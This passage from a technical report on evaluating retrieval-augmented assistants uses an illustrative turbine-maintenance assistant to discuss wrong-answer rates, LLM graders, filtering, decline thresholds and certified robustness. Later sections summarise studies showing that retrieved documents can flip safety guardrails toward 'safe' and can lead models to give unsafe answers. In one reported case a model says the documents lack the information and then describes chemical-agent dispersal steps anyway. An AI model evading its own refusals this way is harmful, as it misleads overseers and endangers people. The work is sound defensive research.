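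Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals among the remaining 24% of questions. Some of those replies may have been refusals, because the models were told to decline when the documents lacked the answer. After a refusal, a technician consults the paper manual, which is far better than getting a wrong waiting time.

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, show how much a single accuracy figure can hide. They gave three small open models the same vector search and the same 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. The results, in percent:

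| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Declined when the search had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9 | 2.8 | 73.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2 | 25.6 | 50.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 51.3 |

The three models were equally accurate, but Apertus gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as Qwen. (Any response that was neither an abstention nor an exact match with the reference counted as wrong, including correct answers in different words.) A degradation plot therefore needs separate curves for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If correct answers fall and abstentions rise by the same amount, the assistant has become less useful but no more dangerous.

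### Robustness scores in RARE

A model can also answer correctly from memory when the context is bad, and a test has to decide whether that counts as success. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, put each question to the model without documents first, and what they then require depends on the result:

| | Context contains the answer | Context lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right without documents | Answer correctly | Answer correctly |
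| Model was wrong without documents | Answer correctly | Reply "no such info" |

The reply to version *i* of the question with version *j* of the documents gets a score *f*ᵢⱼ of 1 if it meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. With *U* question versions and *V* document versions, overall robustness is the average over every combination:

$$R_{\text{overall}}=\frac{1}{UV}\sum_{i=1}^{U}\sum_{j=1}^{V} f_{ij}$$

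Each question appears in its original form and in versions with altered characters, altered words, different grammar or added irrelevant information. The document versions are the original passage, a copy with the answer deleted, a copy translated into another language and back, and real search results.

Three narrower scores use parts of the same grid. Query robustness keeps the right passage and averages over the altered questions. Document robustness keeps the original question and averages over the altered passages. Retrieval robustness also keeps the original question, but averages over the top three passages returned by each of three search models.

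The benchmark contains 48,322 questions about company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes. (The abstract gives 400 documents, but the breakdown by subject adds up to 527.) GPT-4.1 extracted facts from the documents, and software linked facts from different passages into questions that require more than one of them. Zeng and colleagues ran about 6,000 of the questions:

| Model | Query | Document | Retrieval | Overall |
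|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.583 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.584 | 0.490 | 0.583 | 0.555 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 | 0.422 |
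| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.542 |

Larger models usually did better, but GPT-4.1 mini scored below the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, and Qwen3 32B scored slightly below the 14B model. Questions that needed several passages were harder in most settings. Seven of the nine models did worst with altered documents, although the paper says all of them did. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini did worst with real search results.

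These scores can't serve as wrong-answer rates because a correct refusal earns the same point as a correct answer, and a needless refusal loses the same point as a false answer. The scoring also conflicts with the prompt's instruction to answer strictly from the context and its example of replying "no such info" when a detail was missing. A model that could have answered correctly from memory but followed this instruction lost a point whenever the passage lacked the answer. It is unclear how often this happened, though it was probably rare for recent company filings. For the turbine assistant, the top right cell of the rules should be "decline", because isolation procedures should not come from the model's memory.

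The deliberate alterations also never put a false statement in a passage. "Document robustness" here covers only missing answers and changed wording, so a high score is no evidence about revision 3.

### The overall wrong-answer rate

Let π be the share of questions that meet a given state of the context, as before, and let *w* be the share of questions in that state that get a wrong answer. Abstentions don't count towards *w*. The overall wrong-answer rate is

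$$W=\sum_{s}\pi_s w_s$$

For the turbine assistant, with illustrative figures throughout:

| State of the context | Share of questions | Wrong-answer rate in that state | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Insufficient or distracting | 8% | 20% | 1.60% |
| False or conflicting | 2% | 50% | 1.00% |
| All questions | 100% | | 3.05% |

Degraded context accounts for 2.60 of the 3.05 percentage points, or about 85% of the wrong answers. Eliminating every error made with sound context would only lower the total to 2.60%, whereas halving the wrong answers in the middle row would lower it to 2.25%. Since the states can overlap, the developer needs a rule that assigns each question to exactly one row. For example, any question whose context contains a relevant false statement could go in the third row.

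Clean, worst-case and mixed tests each measure a different part of this table. A clean test gives every question sound context, so it measures the 0.5% and shows whether the model can use good evidence. A worst-case test forces one bad state on every question, so it measures a figure such as the 50%, which technicians would face if a server fault left only revision 3 in the corpus. A mixed test runs the real search over the whole corpus and measures the 3.05% directly, provided that its documents and questions resemble those in real use. The three tests can rank systems differently. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3-32B came first of five models with clean documents but fourth with the mixed corpus.

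A mixed test of 900 questions from real use would include only about 18 with false or conflicting context, too few to show how the assistant handles it. It is more efficient to create each context state deliberately for a few hundred questions, then weight the results by how often each state occurs in real use.

The weights still have to come from real use. Someone who knows which revisions are valid could label the state of the context for a sample of logged questions and their retrieved passages. If 10 of 500 had false or conflicting context, the true share could be from about 1.1% to 3.6%. If the share with sound context changes to compensate, this uncertainty alone would put the total between 2.6% and 3.9%.

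The total also gives a wrong paint code and a wrong waiting time equal weight. Isolation questions need a separate calculation with their own weights.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the wrong-answer rate is below 1%, and plans to test until the number of correct or declined answers in a row is convincing. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system with a rate of exactly 1% should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

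$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.07, so the developer needs 299 tests. With *p* = 0.001 it is 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answer. Both numbers assume that no test fails. To support the 1% claim with one failure, the developer would have to plan for 473 tests. Repairing the fault and repeating the same 299 questions doesn't support the claim, because the developer fitted the repair to those questions.

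An assistant that declines every question would also pass, so the result means little without the abstention rate.

The calculation assumes that the tests come from real use. The illustrative assistant above has a wrong-answer rate of 3.05% and would pass all 299 tests drawn from real use about once in 10,000 attempts. If the developer uses only questions with sound context, the wrong-answer rate in the test falls to 0.5%, and the assistant passes 22% of the time. If it passes, the developer would claim a rate below 1% when the rate in real use is 3.05%. Test questions tend to have sound context because the people who write them have the current manual open and spell terms such as "isolate" correctly.

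The tests must also be independent, and for a retrieval system they usually aren't. If 299 questions cover about 30 procedures, with ten questions each, one outdated procedure can spoil ten answers together. A common approximation for questions in groups of *m*, with correlation ρ between results in the same group, is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With *m* = 10 and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the 299 tests are equivalent to about 54 independent tests, and 54 passes support only a claim that the failure rate is below 5.4%. Asking one question in ten wordings is useful for finding weaknesses, but it adds much less to the effective number of tests than asking ten different questions.

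Even a sound result applies only to the system as tested. After a change to the model version or prompt, or the addition of a new batch of manuals, earlier passes may no longer apply.

Finally, the grader, whether a person or a program, must catch every wrong answer. If it misses one in five, 299 apparent passes support only an error rate below 1.25%, and the original claim of below 1% needs 373 passes.

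### Language models as graders

Grading thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so developers usually have a language model do it. Most evaluation pipelines treat the model's grades as correct or apply rough corrections, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested how often language models miss wrong answers when used as graders. They changed one fact consistently in all the passages for a question, for example turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and the same three models then graded the answers against the originals. Depending on which model answered and which graded, the graders caught between 77.8% and 90.6% of the answers that repeated the planted error. They caught only 67% of the answers that gave both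 the true and the false value, though there were just 45 of these. An assistant might answer this way if it retrieved revisions 3 and 4 of a document together.

The graders were not clearly lenient towards their own model's errors. They could also see the true passages, unlike a grader that sees only revision 3.

GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper grader, did worse. In von Däniken and colleagues' experiments on HotpotQA, it accepted 32% to 43% of the answers counted as wrong, though some of those may have been correct but worded differently. It put Qwen's success rate at 52%, while exact matching gave about 33%. One set of results in the paper gives 21% instead, which does not fit the grader's error rates. Adding 5,000 machine-graded answers to 200 graded by people barely narrowed the uncertainty.

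Other graders make the opposite error and reject correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of answers, and nearly all the disagreements were correct answers that the grader had rejected, often because they left out a detail. For *LazyMem* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents, three annotators checked 3,768 machine grades and overturned 294, of which 293 were correct answers marked wrong. On another benchmark, the same audit found both kinds of error. Some of the wrongly accepted answers named the right thing but gave a wrong time or quantity, as a maintenance answer would if it gave the right procedure but the wrong number of minutes.

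Agreement also depends on what the grader has to judge. *DKL* (2026) reports about 97% agreement with people on answers written from retrieved text and 84% on answers from memory. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 agreed moderately with human raters on whether answers followed the documents, but only slightly on whether they were correct, with a kappa of 0.144 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It also gave higher correctness scores than the human raters on average. These rates may not hold for turbine manuals.

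Developers can measure the grader's error and correct for it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates from a sample that people have also graded: the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, *q*₁, and the share of wrong answers that it rejects, *q*₀. If it accepts a share *p̂* of all answers, the corrected estimate of the true share of correct answers is

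$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{\hat{p}+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

The grader in *Beyond Case Law* had a *q*₁ of about 0.85 and a *q*₀ of about 0.97. Suppose it graded the turbine assistant and, ignoring abstentions, 3.05% of the answers were wrong and the rest correct. It would mark 17.5% of the answers as wrong, but five out of six of those would actually be correct. The formula recovers 3.05%, but only if *q*₁ is exact. If the sample gave a *q*₁ of 0.86, the formula would return 4.2%, and with 0.84 it would return 1.9%. Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval, and in one of their examples it takes about 200 human-graded answers to get it narrower than 10 percentage points. That may be precise enough to compare two chatbots, but not to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

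When errors are rare, it is safer to have people check every answer the grader rejects, plus a random sample of those it accepts. The first check shows which rejections are correct, and the second gives an estimate of how many errors the grader misses.

The correction also goes wrong if the grader's error rates differ between the systems it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology and mathematics questions, measuring the grader's error rates on one model and reusing them for the other. In one subject, the corrected results favoured the worse model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 for each model separately, because a low value makes any correction unstable and a large difference between models means that error rates from one shouldn't be used for the other.

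The same problem can arise within a degradation test. A grader checked only on answers from sound context may do worse on the fluent, plausible errors that the K3 procedures cause. The test would then understate how much wrong answers increase as context gets worse, so the human-graded sample should include answers from every level of degradation.

Refusals are hard to count too. Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT used the prescribed refusal wording in 24.67% of its replies to unanswerable English questions, but a model grader counted 45.00% of the same replies as refusals. Text matching isn't a safe alternative to model graders. RARE accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it, so it would match "5 minutes" (the illustrative wait in revision 3) with "15 minutes" (the wait in revision 4).

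### Familiar questions and artificial noise

A test loses its value when models learn its questions in training. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) reran RGB with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, and its accuracy did not fall as the noise rose. When the documents contained false statements, it still answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. They attribute this to the newer model's stored knowledge. RGB's questions came from news that was recent in 2023, so GPT-4o-mini may have learned many of the answers in training. Its steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would use a private manual.

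First asking every question without documents, as RARE does, shows how many the model can answer from memory. The turbine assistant's developer can also change the wait in a test copy of revision 4 to 17 minutes, a value that appears in no real manual, so that an answer of "17 minutes" shows the assistant used the passage.

Artificial faults are convenient because the developer knows exactly what is wrong with each passage, but they may not resemble real ones. Yang and colleagues offer their benchmark for comparing systems, not for predicting failure rates, partly because a single model wrote all the errors. Machine-written questions can also be faulty. *DKL* found a noticeable share of badly formed ones in its test sets.

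A bad scan might lose a decimal point, a table heading and half a warning at once, and tests that change only one property don't produce that combination. The developer can collect such cases from the assistant's own logs and incident reports, then test the assistant on them alongside the artificial ones. If the assistant gets 20% of the artificial cases wrong and 40% of the real ones (illustrative figures), the developer should use the 40% in the formula.

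## Filtering documents, declining to answer and handing over to a person

A developer can protect users at four points: after the search but before the documents enter the prompt, during the model's training, after the model drafts an answer but before it appears on screen, and when a person reads the answer.

| Measure | Context it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering passages | Distracting | Sometimes removes the needed passage |
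| Searching again | Insufficient, if the corpus holds the answer | Time, and new distracting passages |
| Training on noisy context | Mostly distracting | New training for every new model |
| Checking statements against sources | Insufficient and distracting | Extra computing, and correct answers withheld |
| Review by a person | Any, if the person knows something the passages don't contain | Staff time |

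### Filtering passages and searching again

The simplest filter sets a minimum relevance score and discards every passage below it. This removes the page on painting the tower but is unlikely to remove the K3 isolation procedure, which scores high because it resembles the right one. Labels work better in this case, because ordinary software can use them to remove K3 passages and withdrawn revisions without judging the text. This requires every passage to be labelled with its turbine type and revision status, people to keep the labels correct, and the system to know which turbine the technician is working on.

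Filters also discard evidence. Suppose the retriever finds the needed passage for 950 of 1,000 questions and the filter wrongly removes it for 2% of those, or 19 (illustrative figures). The model then lacks the passage for 69 questions instead of 50.

Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, filter inside the model instead of deleting text. A separate encoder turns each token *j* of the retrieved passages into a vector *C*ⱼ. A small gate compares that vector with *h*, the language model's internal state after it has read the question, and gives the token a weight:

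$$w_j=\mu_j\,\sigma\!\left(W^\top[C_j;h]+a\right)$$

The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, *W* and *a* are learned during training, and μⱼ is a learned weight for the token's position. The software sums the weighted vectors, scales the result and adds it to *h*, without putting the passages in the prompt.

To test the filter, the researchers replaced 33% and then 66% of the retrieved text with unrelated passages from medical Wikipedia. Accuracy fell less with ReFilter than with the methods they compared it with. Medical text is easy to tell apart from the general-knowledge passages that these questions need, so the result is weak evidence about K3 procedures. Random replacement also removes evidence. The researchers' tuning selected three passages per question, and replacing two leaves the best passage in place only about one time in three. A system that relied less on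 its documents would also lose less accuracy in this test, whether or not it was good at filtering.

ReFilter's comparison of variants is more informative. On a small Qwen model, the average score (F1, the word overlap with the reference answer) was 22.2 without token weights, 24.1 when the filter weighted whole passages and 25.2 when it weighted single tokens, so weighting whole passages gave most of the gain. ReFilter took about a third longer than ordinary RAG for a single question (280 against 212 milliseconds) but was faster in large batches, and it needed 675 MB of extra storage. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which commercial models don't usually offer. The gate's input doesn't show whether a manual is still valid, so there is no basis for the gate to give "5 minutes" from revision 3 a lower weight than "15 minutes" from revision 4 (the turbine figures are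 illustrative throughout).

Whether a filter helps depends on the model that reads its output. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee and colleagues used a second model to re-sort the retrieved passages before the main model read them. Average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 60.1% to 59.7% for an untuned Llama 3 8B, but rose from 64.2% to 68.0% for a version that other researchers had trained to cope with noise. Developers should therefore choose a filter's settings by testing the final answers of the model they intend to use.

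When a filter leaves too little to answer from, the system can reword the question and search again. This can help when the technician mistyped the question or phrased it vaguely. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 questions lack the needed passage, a sufficiency check notices 40 of them, and the second search finds the passage for half of those 40. Twenty questions then get their passage and 30 still don't. If nobody uploaded revision 4, no number of searches will find it, and each new attempt may bring back something that only looks like an answer. The system therefore needs a limit on repeat searches, after which the assistant declines to answer. Lee and colleagues note that extra steps like these generally add computing time and let errors carry over from one step to the next.

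### Training the model on bad context

Developers can also train the model itself to cope with bad passages. An early example is Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*. They prepared four versions of each training question. One had only a passage with the answer, and the others added an unrelated passage, a similar passage without the answer, or a false passage. At each step, the software measured the model's error (the "loss") on all four versions and trained on the worst, with a penalty for the gap between worst and best:

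$$L = L_{\max} + 0.1\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2$$

The model also had to learn, as a side task, which kind of noise it was reading. These are the exact-match scores for Llama 2 7B, in percent:

| Training | Right passage only | With unrelated passage | With similar passage | With false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Right passages only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
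| All four versions of each question | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| Adaptive | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

Training on clean passages alone added 22 points in the first column, so much of the gain over the untrained model comes from learning to answer in the expected form. Training on every kind of noise then raised scores more than the adaptive method, which added another 2.5 points on average.

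The score in the last column may overstate how well the model handles conflicting passages. It is only a point below the clean score, although the two passages give different answers and nothing in the prompt shows which is right. Each false passage was a true one with the answer replaced, so the model may have learned to spot the replacement, or it may have remembered the answer from Wikipedia. Neither clue would be available with Revision 3, because it was a correct document when the manufacturer issued it. Every training example also included the right passage, so this training did not teach the model to decline.

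Lee and colleagues tried to teach a model first to decline and then to extract relevant information. They used about 400 questions to find the neurons (small computing units inside the model) that contribute most when the model reads a relevant passage, and those that contribute most when it reads an irrelevant one. They kept 100 of each and 30 that respond to both. They first trained the "irrelevant" neurons so that the model ends its reply at once when the context is useless. They then trained all three groups, together with the three layers where the noise-related neurons cluster, so that the model summarises only the relevant parts of mixed passages.

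The first stage alone lowered average accuracy over five datasets from 62.1% to 61.2%, apparently because the model also suppressed useful evidence. Both stages together raised it to 68.5%. The individual neurons were useful mainly for identifying which layers to train. Accuracy was 68.2% when the second stage trained only the layers, but 63.7% when the researchers picked neurons at random and used those to choose the layers.

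The full method raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 79.2% to 86.7% when the context contained the answer, and from 20.4% to 25.8% when it didn't. Lee and colleagues interpret the second gain as a lower risk of hallucination. But those extra correct answers must come from the model's memory or from guesses. Amiraz and colleagues found the same side effect when they trained on hard distractors. Accuracy also doesn't show how often the model declined to answer. Both training methods change the model's weights, so the developer has to repeat the training and the tests for each new model.

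### Checking statements against their sources

A citation checker applies the faithfulness test to the draft answer before anyone sees it. A statement fails if it cites nothing or if the passage it cites doesn't support it.

Such a checker would have many citation errors to find. Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four AI search engines in 2023. According to the essay *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' sentences on average, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those products have since changed, but in the more recent CiteVQA results, models also gave right answers with wrong citations.

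What the software does after a failed check matters as much as the check. In an encyclopedia answer, it can delete the unsupported sentence and keep the rest. In an isolation procedure, deleting an unsupported "wait 15 minutes" leaves a procedure that goes straight from switching off the breaker to opening the cabinet door. If any step of a procedure fails the check, the software should withhold the whole answer.

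The faithfulness check compares the draft only with the retrieved passage, so it cannot catch a false source. The checker receives the same passage and the same draft with its 5-minute wait whether revision 3 is still valid or the manufacturer has withdrawn it, so even a better model can only give the same result in both cases.

When revisions 3 and 4 are both in the context, a checker that reads only the cited passage will accept an answer of 5 minutes that cites revision 3. A checker that compares each statement with every retrieved passage can detect the conflict with revision 4, but it also raises false alarms, for example when a K3 procedure in the same context conflicts with a correct answer about the K4.

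### How much to decline

A check like this stops different shares of the wrong answers in different states of the context. Let *c* be the share it stops in each state. The wrong answers that still reach technicians are

$$W'=\sum_s \pi_s w_s(1-c_s)$$

The turbine assistant gave wrong answers to 3.05% of all questions. Suppose the check stops 80% of the wrong answers that come from insufficient or distracting context and 30% of those from false or conflicting context, and none of the few that occur with sound context. (All figures in the next two tables are illustrative.)

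| State of the context | Wrong before the check | Share stopped | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.45% | 0% | 0.45% |
| Insufficient or distracting | 1.60% | 80% | 0.32% |
| False or conflicting | 1.00% | 30% | 0.70% |
| All questions | 3.05% | | 1.47% |

The check halves the number of wrong answers. False or conflicting context causes a third of them without the check and almost half (48%) with it, although only 2% of questions have such context. The next improvement should probably be to the documents. If better control of revisions cut that 2% to 1%, the total rate of wrong answers would fall from 1.47% to 1.12% without any change to the model or the check.

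The table leaves out the correct answers that the check withholds. If it wrongly stops 5% of the correct answers given with sound context, it withholds about 45 of them per 1,000 questions in order to stop 16 wrong ones. The developer can make the check more lenient or stricter, with results such as these per 1,000 questions:

| Setting | Share of wrong answers stopped (insufficient or distracting; false or conflicting) | Wrong answers that get through | Correct answers withheld |
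|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0%; 0% | 30.5 | 0 |
| Lenient | 60%; 20% | 18.9 | 9 |
| As above | 80%; 30% | 14.7 | 45 |
| Strict | 95%; 40% | 11.3 | 179 |

The lenient setting costs less than one correct answer for each wrong one it stops. Moving from there to the middle setting costs between eight and nine correct answers for each additional wrong one, and moving on to the strict setting costs about 40. Whether that is worth paying depends on the question. If declining costs *C*_d (a phone call, say) and a wrong answer costs *C*_w, the assistant should decline whenever its estimated chance of being wrong exceeds

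$$p^*=\frac{C_d}{C_w}$$

The limit is 20% if a wrong paint code is as bad as five phone calls, and 1% if a wrong waiting time is as bad as a hundred. Both ratios are illustrative, and the second is surely too low for an injury. A single limit for all questions would be too strict for paint or too lax for isolation.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the chance of error. When revision 3 is the only revision in the context, the passage is sufficient, the model is confident and the estimated chance of error is low. Changing the limit has little effect on these cases, which is why false or conflicting context causes more than half of the remaining errors at the strict setting.

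The 1.47% is the share of all questions that the assistant answers wrongly. If it answers 900 of every 1,000 questions (an illustrative figure), 1.63% of its answers are wrong. A developer needs both percentages, because even a useless check that withheld every tenth answer at random would cut the first by a tenth and leave the second unchanged.

There is also no single best design to copy. A 2025 study by Peng and colleagues, cited in *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, tested RAG systems on six classes of requests that a system should not answer as asked, such as vague questions and questions with false premises. No configuration did best on both answerable and unanswerable requests across all the datasets.

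Someone has to answer the questions that the assistant declines. With the middle setting, the check stops about 61 answers per 1,000 questions. If each takes an expert ten minutes, that is about ten hours of work, not counting the questions that the model declined by itself. About three quarters of the stopped answers were right, so an expert who sees the drafts will approve most of them and may start to do so out of habit. It would be safer to send the expert the question and the reason for the stop, without the draft, and let the expert look up the answer in the controlled manual. An expert who reads only the passages that the assistant retrieved is no more able to recognise revision 3 than the checker was.

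### Checks that change their verdict

The 80% and 30% in the example also depend on the check working equally well whatever the retriever returns. Evidence from guardrails, a related kind of check, suggests that it does not. A guardrail is a separate model that labels a question or an answer safe or unsafe, for example to block instructions for making a weapon. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change the label.

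They took 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. Five guardrails judged every question with and without the passages. They also judged 54,179 answers from eight language models, again with and without the passages beside the question. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the label changes:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{cases with a different label once the documents are present}}{\text{all cases}}$$

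On average, 10.9% of the labels on questions and 8.4% of the labels on answers flipped. The rate for questions ranged from 3% to 24% across guardrails. Of the question flips, 72% went from right to wrong, as did 64% of the 150 answer flips that the researchers labelled by hand.

One document was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding more made little difference. On 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of the labels flipped, but only a third of those flips were errors. Ordinary encyclopedia text seems to push the guardrails towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms and hides some real dangers. More reasoning effort lowered the flip rate by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in the one guardrail that could be tested this way. Instructions to ignore the documents reduced the flips in many cases, but for four of the five guardrails that judged questions,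 a larger share of the remaining flips were errors.

These guardrails look for harmful content, so their flip rates don't apply to a citation checker. Developers can also avoid the problem with a guardrail by not showing it the documents, but a citation checker needs them to check the answer. The same method can still be used to test a citation checker, and it needs no correct labels. The turbine assistant's developer can run the checker on each statement twice, first with the cited passage alone and then with four K3 procedures added, and count how often the verdict changes.

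The model's own refusals can also become less reliable. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: without documents, with a document containing the harmful answer, with documents on the subject that lack the answer, and with random harmless documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it.

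All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful answer, even though every document came from Wikipedia. Random documents made all of them safer than no documents, partly because the models replied that the information was missing. On-topic documents without the answer made only one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, clearly less safe. Phi-4 became slightly less safe but still rarely gave unsafe answers, and the other three gave them about as often as without documents, or less often. An and colleagues (2025) suggested that harmless documents make models less safe in general. These results support that only for some models, and they come from a single run with judges that agreed only moderately.

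Every model did worst when a harmless document contained the answer to a harmful request. A manual that explains how to bypass an interlock for a factory test is harmless for the right reader, but it also gives the answer to someone who wants to defeat the interlock. When asked about dispersing a chemical agent, the Qwen model first replied that the documents did not contain the information and then described the steps anyway. A maintenance assistant could fail in the same way by saying that the manual gives no waiting time and then adding that 5 minutes is typical. Software that looks for the opening words of a refusal would count that reply as safe.

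### What people do with citations

The last check is the technician, who can follow the citation and read the manual. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, studied how citations affect readers' trust. Each of their 303 participants asked ten questions of their own choice and rated ChatGPT's answers for trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations with each answer. The citations were either search results for that answer or links from other people's questions.

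Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random links, though they trusted random links less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect is statistically clear but small. Based on the published test result, the number of citations accounts for about 0.7% of the variation in the ratings. The test also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even a small increase in trust from a random link is unwarranted, because the link adds no evidence.

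Participants checked citations in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them, and 83 of 197 people checked at least once. Checking meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address, so even fewer may have read a source. Those who checked gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues expected this, reasoning that people monitor what they don't trust, but the experiment can't show whether doubt led to checking or the reverse.

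Figures from everyday searches are lower. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries (1% of the time, according to The Decoder). Neither group had much to lose from a wrong answer. A technician working at a high-voltage cabinet has more reason to check sources, but gloves, a small screen and a schedule make checking harder.

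Suppose technicians open the source for 10% of answers and recognise an outdated or conflicting one half the time (illustrative figures). They would then catch 5% of the wrong answers caused by false or conflicting context, which affect 0.70% of questions, and the total would fall from 1.47% to about 1.44%. The earlier estimate for isolation questions assumed that technicians notice a quarter of the outdated waiting times. If they open the source for only 10% of answers, they must notice most of these from the answer itself, so the turbine type and revision number should appear next to the waiting time rather than behind a link.

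Even a technician who reads the cited page of revision 3 will find the answer confirmed there. A label on the cabinet door with the discharge time would contradict the answer, and so would a reading from a voltage tester.

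## What certified and statistical guarantees cover

Developers can measure the error rates of filters and checks but can't prove them, and a measured rate may not hold for documents unlike those tested. Two families of methods come with mathematical proofs. Certified robustness guarantees that an answer stays correct even if a limited number of retrieved passages are false, whatever they contain. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold, with a proven limit on how often the threshold will fail on similar future cases.

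### A vote among passages

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages and the model answers the technician's question ten times, reading one passage each time. Eight answers say 15 minutes and two say 5, and the system gives the answer with the most votes. (The turbine figures are again illustrative.) If someone alters two of the eight correct passages, the vote becomes 6 to 4 and the right answer still wins. A third alteration makes it 5 to 5. Each alteration takes one vote from the leader and can give it to the runner-up, so with vote counts *v*₁ and *v*₂, the leading answer survives *c* alterations whenever

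$$v_1-v_2>2c$$

The limit on how much altered passages can affect the answer holds whatever those passages say. An ordinary prompt has no such limit, because the model reads everything together and one persuasive passage can change the whole answer.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a system called RobustRAG on this idea. Plain voting works for multiple-choice questions, but in free text it would count "15 minutes" and "a quarter of an hour" as different answers, so they developed two other ways to combine the answers.

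The keyword method extracts the informative words and phrases from each separate answer and counts each one once per answer. A false passage can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. With ten answers, the system keeps the keywords that occur in at least two and asks the model to answer the question from those keywords alone.

To certify a test question, the software identifies the keywords that a false passage could add to or remove from the list. It then has the model answer using every combination of these keywords, and certifies the question only if all the answers are correct. If there are more than 15 such keywords, there are at least 65,536 combinations, and the software counts the question as unprotected.

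In the decoding method, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up the probabilities. No probability exceeds 1, so one false passage can change one token's lead over another by at most 1. For long answers, whenever the lead is small, the system uses the token the model would choose without documents. In a biography, that token usually just completes a phrase, but in an isolation procedure it could supply a waiting time from the model's memory.

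### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which the proof succeeds. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 with the ten top-ranked passages, when an attacker can insert one passage with any content at any rank. The first row uses plain voting, and the other rows use the keyword method. All figures are percentages except those for the biographies, which a language model scored from 0 to 100.

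| Task | No documents | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news, multiple choice | 8.0 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| Recent news, short answers | 2.0 | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 24.6 | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| Biographies | 12.6 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

For 37% of the Natural Questions, no single inserted passage could make the system answer wrongly. The other 63% include questions it gets wrong anyway and questions for which the proof fails although no known attack works. Under two actual attacks, the system answered about 53% of all the Natural Questions correctly.

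False documents can't affect a model that reads none, so the guarantee can fairly be compared with the model's accuracy without retrieval. GPT-3.5 passes this comparison in every row of the table, but the smaller Mistral 7B does not. On Natural Questions, Mistral 7B had a certified accuracy of 26% to 29% and answered 30% correctly without retrieval. For questions about a private manual, even a modest guarantee is better than relying on the model's memory.

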